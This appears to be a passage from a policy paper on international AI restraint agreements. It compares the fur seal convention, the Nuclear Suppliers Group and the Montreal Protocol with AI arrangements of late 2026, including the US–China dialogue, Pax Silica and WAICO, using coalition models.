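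This works for seals because one government can hand skins to another, but a government cannot hand over part of its safety from an AI catastrophe. A share of AI companies' profits would be easier to transfer, but it would give the recipient a reason to want more AI development.

Canada and Japan also had to trust the owners of the herds to keep paying. The United States advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, to be recovered later from their share of the skins. If the United States stopped the harvest, it still owed each of them $10,000 a year, unless its herd had fallen below 100,000. Russia and Japan could stop killing during the first five years, but in the last ten they normally had to take at least 5 per cent of their herds each year, so that there would be skins to share.

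In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard refuses payment in installments because the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch. Canada and Japan could accept yearly installments of seal skins because their ships could go back to hunting seals at sea if the skins stopped coming. A state that had paused its frontier AI development for ten years would find it much harder to resume.

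#### One exit and a smaller agreement

The convention ran for at least fifteen years, after which any one state could end it for all four by giving a year's notice. Chander and Tulkens assume a similar threat, under which one exit ends all cooperation. Japan gave notice in 1940 and the convention ended the following year, but the United States and Canada made a provisional agreement in 1942. The exit led to a smaller agreement, as the cartel test assumes, although one case on the eve of a war is weak evidence.

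In 1957, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which renewed the ban on sealing at sea and set up a commission with one member from each state. It expired on 14 October 1984, after the United States failed to ratify an extension. The United States had paid the most under the agreement, but by then it no longer wanted what the agreement produced, because many Americans objected to killing the seals at all.

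### Seven nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. At the time, only a few states could export reactors or the plants that make bomb material. Seven of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

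France and West Germany had the most to give up because they were trying to win a larger share of the export trade. French companies had agreed to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and West Germany had promised Brazil a whole set of fuel plants. The other suppliers did not pay them to stop. The seven settled for terms that all of them could accept. Buyers had to allow inspection of what they bought, and suppliers would use restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. American pressure helped stop both French sales, but West Germany went ahead with Brazil. The group did not require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear sites until 1992.

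The Nuclear Suppliers Group's early agreement fits Barrett's finding that states unable to sustain an ambitious agreement can sustain a modest one that keeps every member in. The group's later growth also fits the models. It had 15 members by 1978, then held no meetings until 1991, by which time inspectors had begun to uncover Iraq's secret weapons program. It now has 48. Most of the newcomers sold few nuclear goods, so they gave up little by joining, although China, which joined in 2004, was a substantial supplier.

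The rules are not legally binding, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have stayed out. As an outsider, Pakistan built its enrichment program on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and his network then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member can keep a newcomer out, and China has blocked India's application since 2016. In 2008, the group had exempted India from the requirement of full inspection after pressure from the United States, the leading state. The exemption let India buy from members without joining and made it a closer partner of the United States.

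The group has lasted half a century without payments. Its members limited what they sold, but those with nuclear weapons kept them. Members had little reason to leave because much of the burden fell on would-be buyers outside the group. Controls on the export of AI chips also limit sales and put much of the burden on outside buyers, so they provide little evidence about whether the states that build frontier AI would restrain themselves.

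### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s the United States and the European Community made roughly three quarters of the world's supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the country would gain far more than it spent on cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. The United States therefore resembled state A under proportional stakes, a large producer that wants restraint out of self-interest. European governments were more reluctant at first.

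Two dozen states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It could not take effect until at least 11 members, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The comparison of groups in the five-state example supports a condition like the second, which depends on the members' capacity rather than their number.

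The founders then used trade restrictions and aid to bring in the rest. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them, so countries that stayed out avoided the cuts but lost trade. In 1990 the founders also agreed to set up a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to make the cuts.

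The fund pays countries more than the models predict they need to join. A country that joins needs less than its full extra cost to be as well off as a free rider, because the other members cut more when it joins. Trade limits reduce the necessary payment further. Because the fund covered the whole cost, developing countries gained by joining, which may explain why so few stayed out.

Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, and the parties have ended about 99 per cent of their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The basic models predict that an agreement this wide and demanding should not hold when cooperation is worth a great deal, but they leave out trade measures and technological change. Chemical companies found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had forecast, so restraint became less of a burden over time. The trade measures, the fund and the substitutes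 all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Nobody yet knows of a cheap substitute for frontier AI that brings the same benefits without the dangers. CFCs are also easier to monitor than AI training, because a secret training run releases nothing that a distant station could measure. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

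### AI arrangements in late 2026

The table gives the share of the world's AI compute held by the members of several AI arrangements that governments have signed or announced. It uses Epoch's count of October 2026 and takes the EU's share as 5 per cent. The ranges allow for states whose small shares nobody has estimated well.

| Arrangement | Members | Share of AI compute (%) | What members agreed to |
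|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | 2 | 82 | Talks, alerts about incidents |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | 72–85 | Protecting chips and other sensitive technology |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 | 77–90 | Securing supply chains |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 | 10–23 | Cooperation and wider access to AI |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU | 87 or more | Studying the risks together |
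| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 | 15–28 | Principles for open and inclusive AI |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | 100 | Discussion |

None of them obliges a state to slow or limit AI development.

#### Washington and Beijing

The dialogue between the United States and China is the only arrangement in the table that resembles the models' small group of capable states. According to the two September 2026 announcements reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The wording is nearly identical, except that the White House uses its preferred name for AI in general, "super intelligence".

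On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

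Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

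If the American account is right, the agreement does limit how states use AI, though not how they develop it. It probably restricts neither side much, since few governments want a machine to start a war on its own. Barrett's worry about treaties that commit states to what they would have done anyway applies here. The agreement may still be useful if each government had feared that the other would give up human control first.

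In the models, if stakes follow world output, a stronger agreement between the United States and China would raise restraint from about 22 to about 36 per cent of the level that would be best for the world. The United States would stay only if China paid it, and China could afford to, since it would gain nearly five times as much as the United States would lose. If stakes followed compute, the United States would pay China instead.

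There are no reports of either side compensating the other for restraint on AI. Trump and Xi have been discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products, either of which could in principle serve as compensation. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that the two sides may prefer to start with trade because it is easier than AI and chips. Keeping trade separate from AI makes early progress more likely but leaves nothing to offer a side that doesn't want to accept limits.

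Chips have not worked as payment either. Bessent says the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is the most advanced chip China can buy under license. He says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is building its own supply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, and Chinese ministries objected. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese AI models. A government with this view sees the other side's gain as its own loss, as in the race models.

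#### A club that grows

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centers for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Taiwan, Canada and the EU attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

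Coalition theory predicts this growth for a club whose outsiders fall behind as it expands. A country that stays out risks losing access to chips and investment, and when it joins, the members gain a supplier or a customer. The club is meant to guard against China, the one large outsider.

Ten of the countries signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavor. Five proposed working groups would carry out the declaration, including one on policies that favor innovation. The declaration describes a common understanding and lists no penalties. Fewer than half of the earlier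 signatories took part, which is consistent with the idea that agreements with stronger content attract fewer members. But the signing took place at a retreat for founders, and other countries may sign later.

By August, 35 countries had signed Pax Silica's AI Opportunity Statement. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, describes it as a commitment to favor growth over strict regulation. The signatories have therefore promised one another to limit the kind of regulation that a restraint agreement would require.

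The club could still support restraint, because its members include several of the states whose chips and machines the leading AI states need. Its closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since both control what outsiders can buy. It is much less certain that the members would ever withhold supplies from the United States, which leads the club.

#### China's organization

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that none of them belongs to the G7 or the EU. By November there were 38 signatories, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* in the Italian newspaper La Verità.

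China holds a tenth of the world's compute, and the members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) together probably hold little more. The other members therefore have almost nothing to restrain, and WAICO does not ask them to. Its aims include expanding cooperation and access to AI and promoting safe and trustworthy systems (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Many members seem to have joined for the access. At the first summit, Iran's delegation asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

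China does offer other states a small benefit. Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years when he opened the conference at which WAICO began, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if all the places went to the other 37 signatories, each country would get about 27 a year. The places go to states that want them, not to states that need persuading to show restraint, so they are better understood as a way to win influence, and perhaps future customers.

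#### The summits and the United Nations

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories have nearly all of the world's compute, but they promised only to work together to understand the risks. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies went further and said that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Governments did not make this promise of restraint, and nobody outside a company can enforce it.

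At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, while China, India and the EU were among about 60 signatories. There were more signatories than at Bletchley, but they accounted for at most 28 per cent of the world's compute, compared with at least 87 per cent for the Bletchley signatories.

The UN process includes even more states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Neither has authority over governments, and in September an American official rejected central international control of AI.

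Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the founding of WAICO that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". The coalition models only partly support this claim, because most governments have little AI development to restrain. These governments could contribute payments, but so far none of these arrangements has a fund like the one for ozone.

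### What a few chosen cases cannot show

The three older agreements match the prediction that restraint begins with the few states that can supply it. Two of them also match the prediction about payments, and the nuclear suppliers, who paid nobody, got modest terms. But these agreements are well known partly because they worked, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. A fair test would also include agreements that failed and ones that no government proposed. It would need estimates of the stakes made in advance, because it is easy to conclude afterwards that whoever paid had the most at stake.

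Governments could also see the problem more clearly in these cases than they can with AI. Officials could count the seals, seismographs recorded India's nuclear test, and scientists had announced the hole in the ozone layer two years before the signing in Montreal. In all three cases the strongest state wanted the agreement early on, whereas the United States now favors growth over regulation. These cases cannot show how the agreements would have fared if the strongest state had been reluctant.

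The closest failed attempt is probably the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States, the only state with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union, several years behind, wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishing violators. In the terms of the race models, the Soviet Union was a capable laggard that faced a bitter rival and chose to catch up. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.
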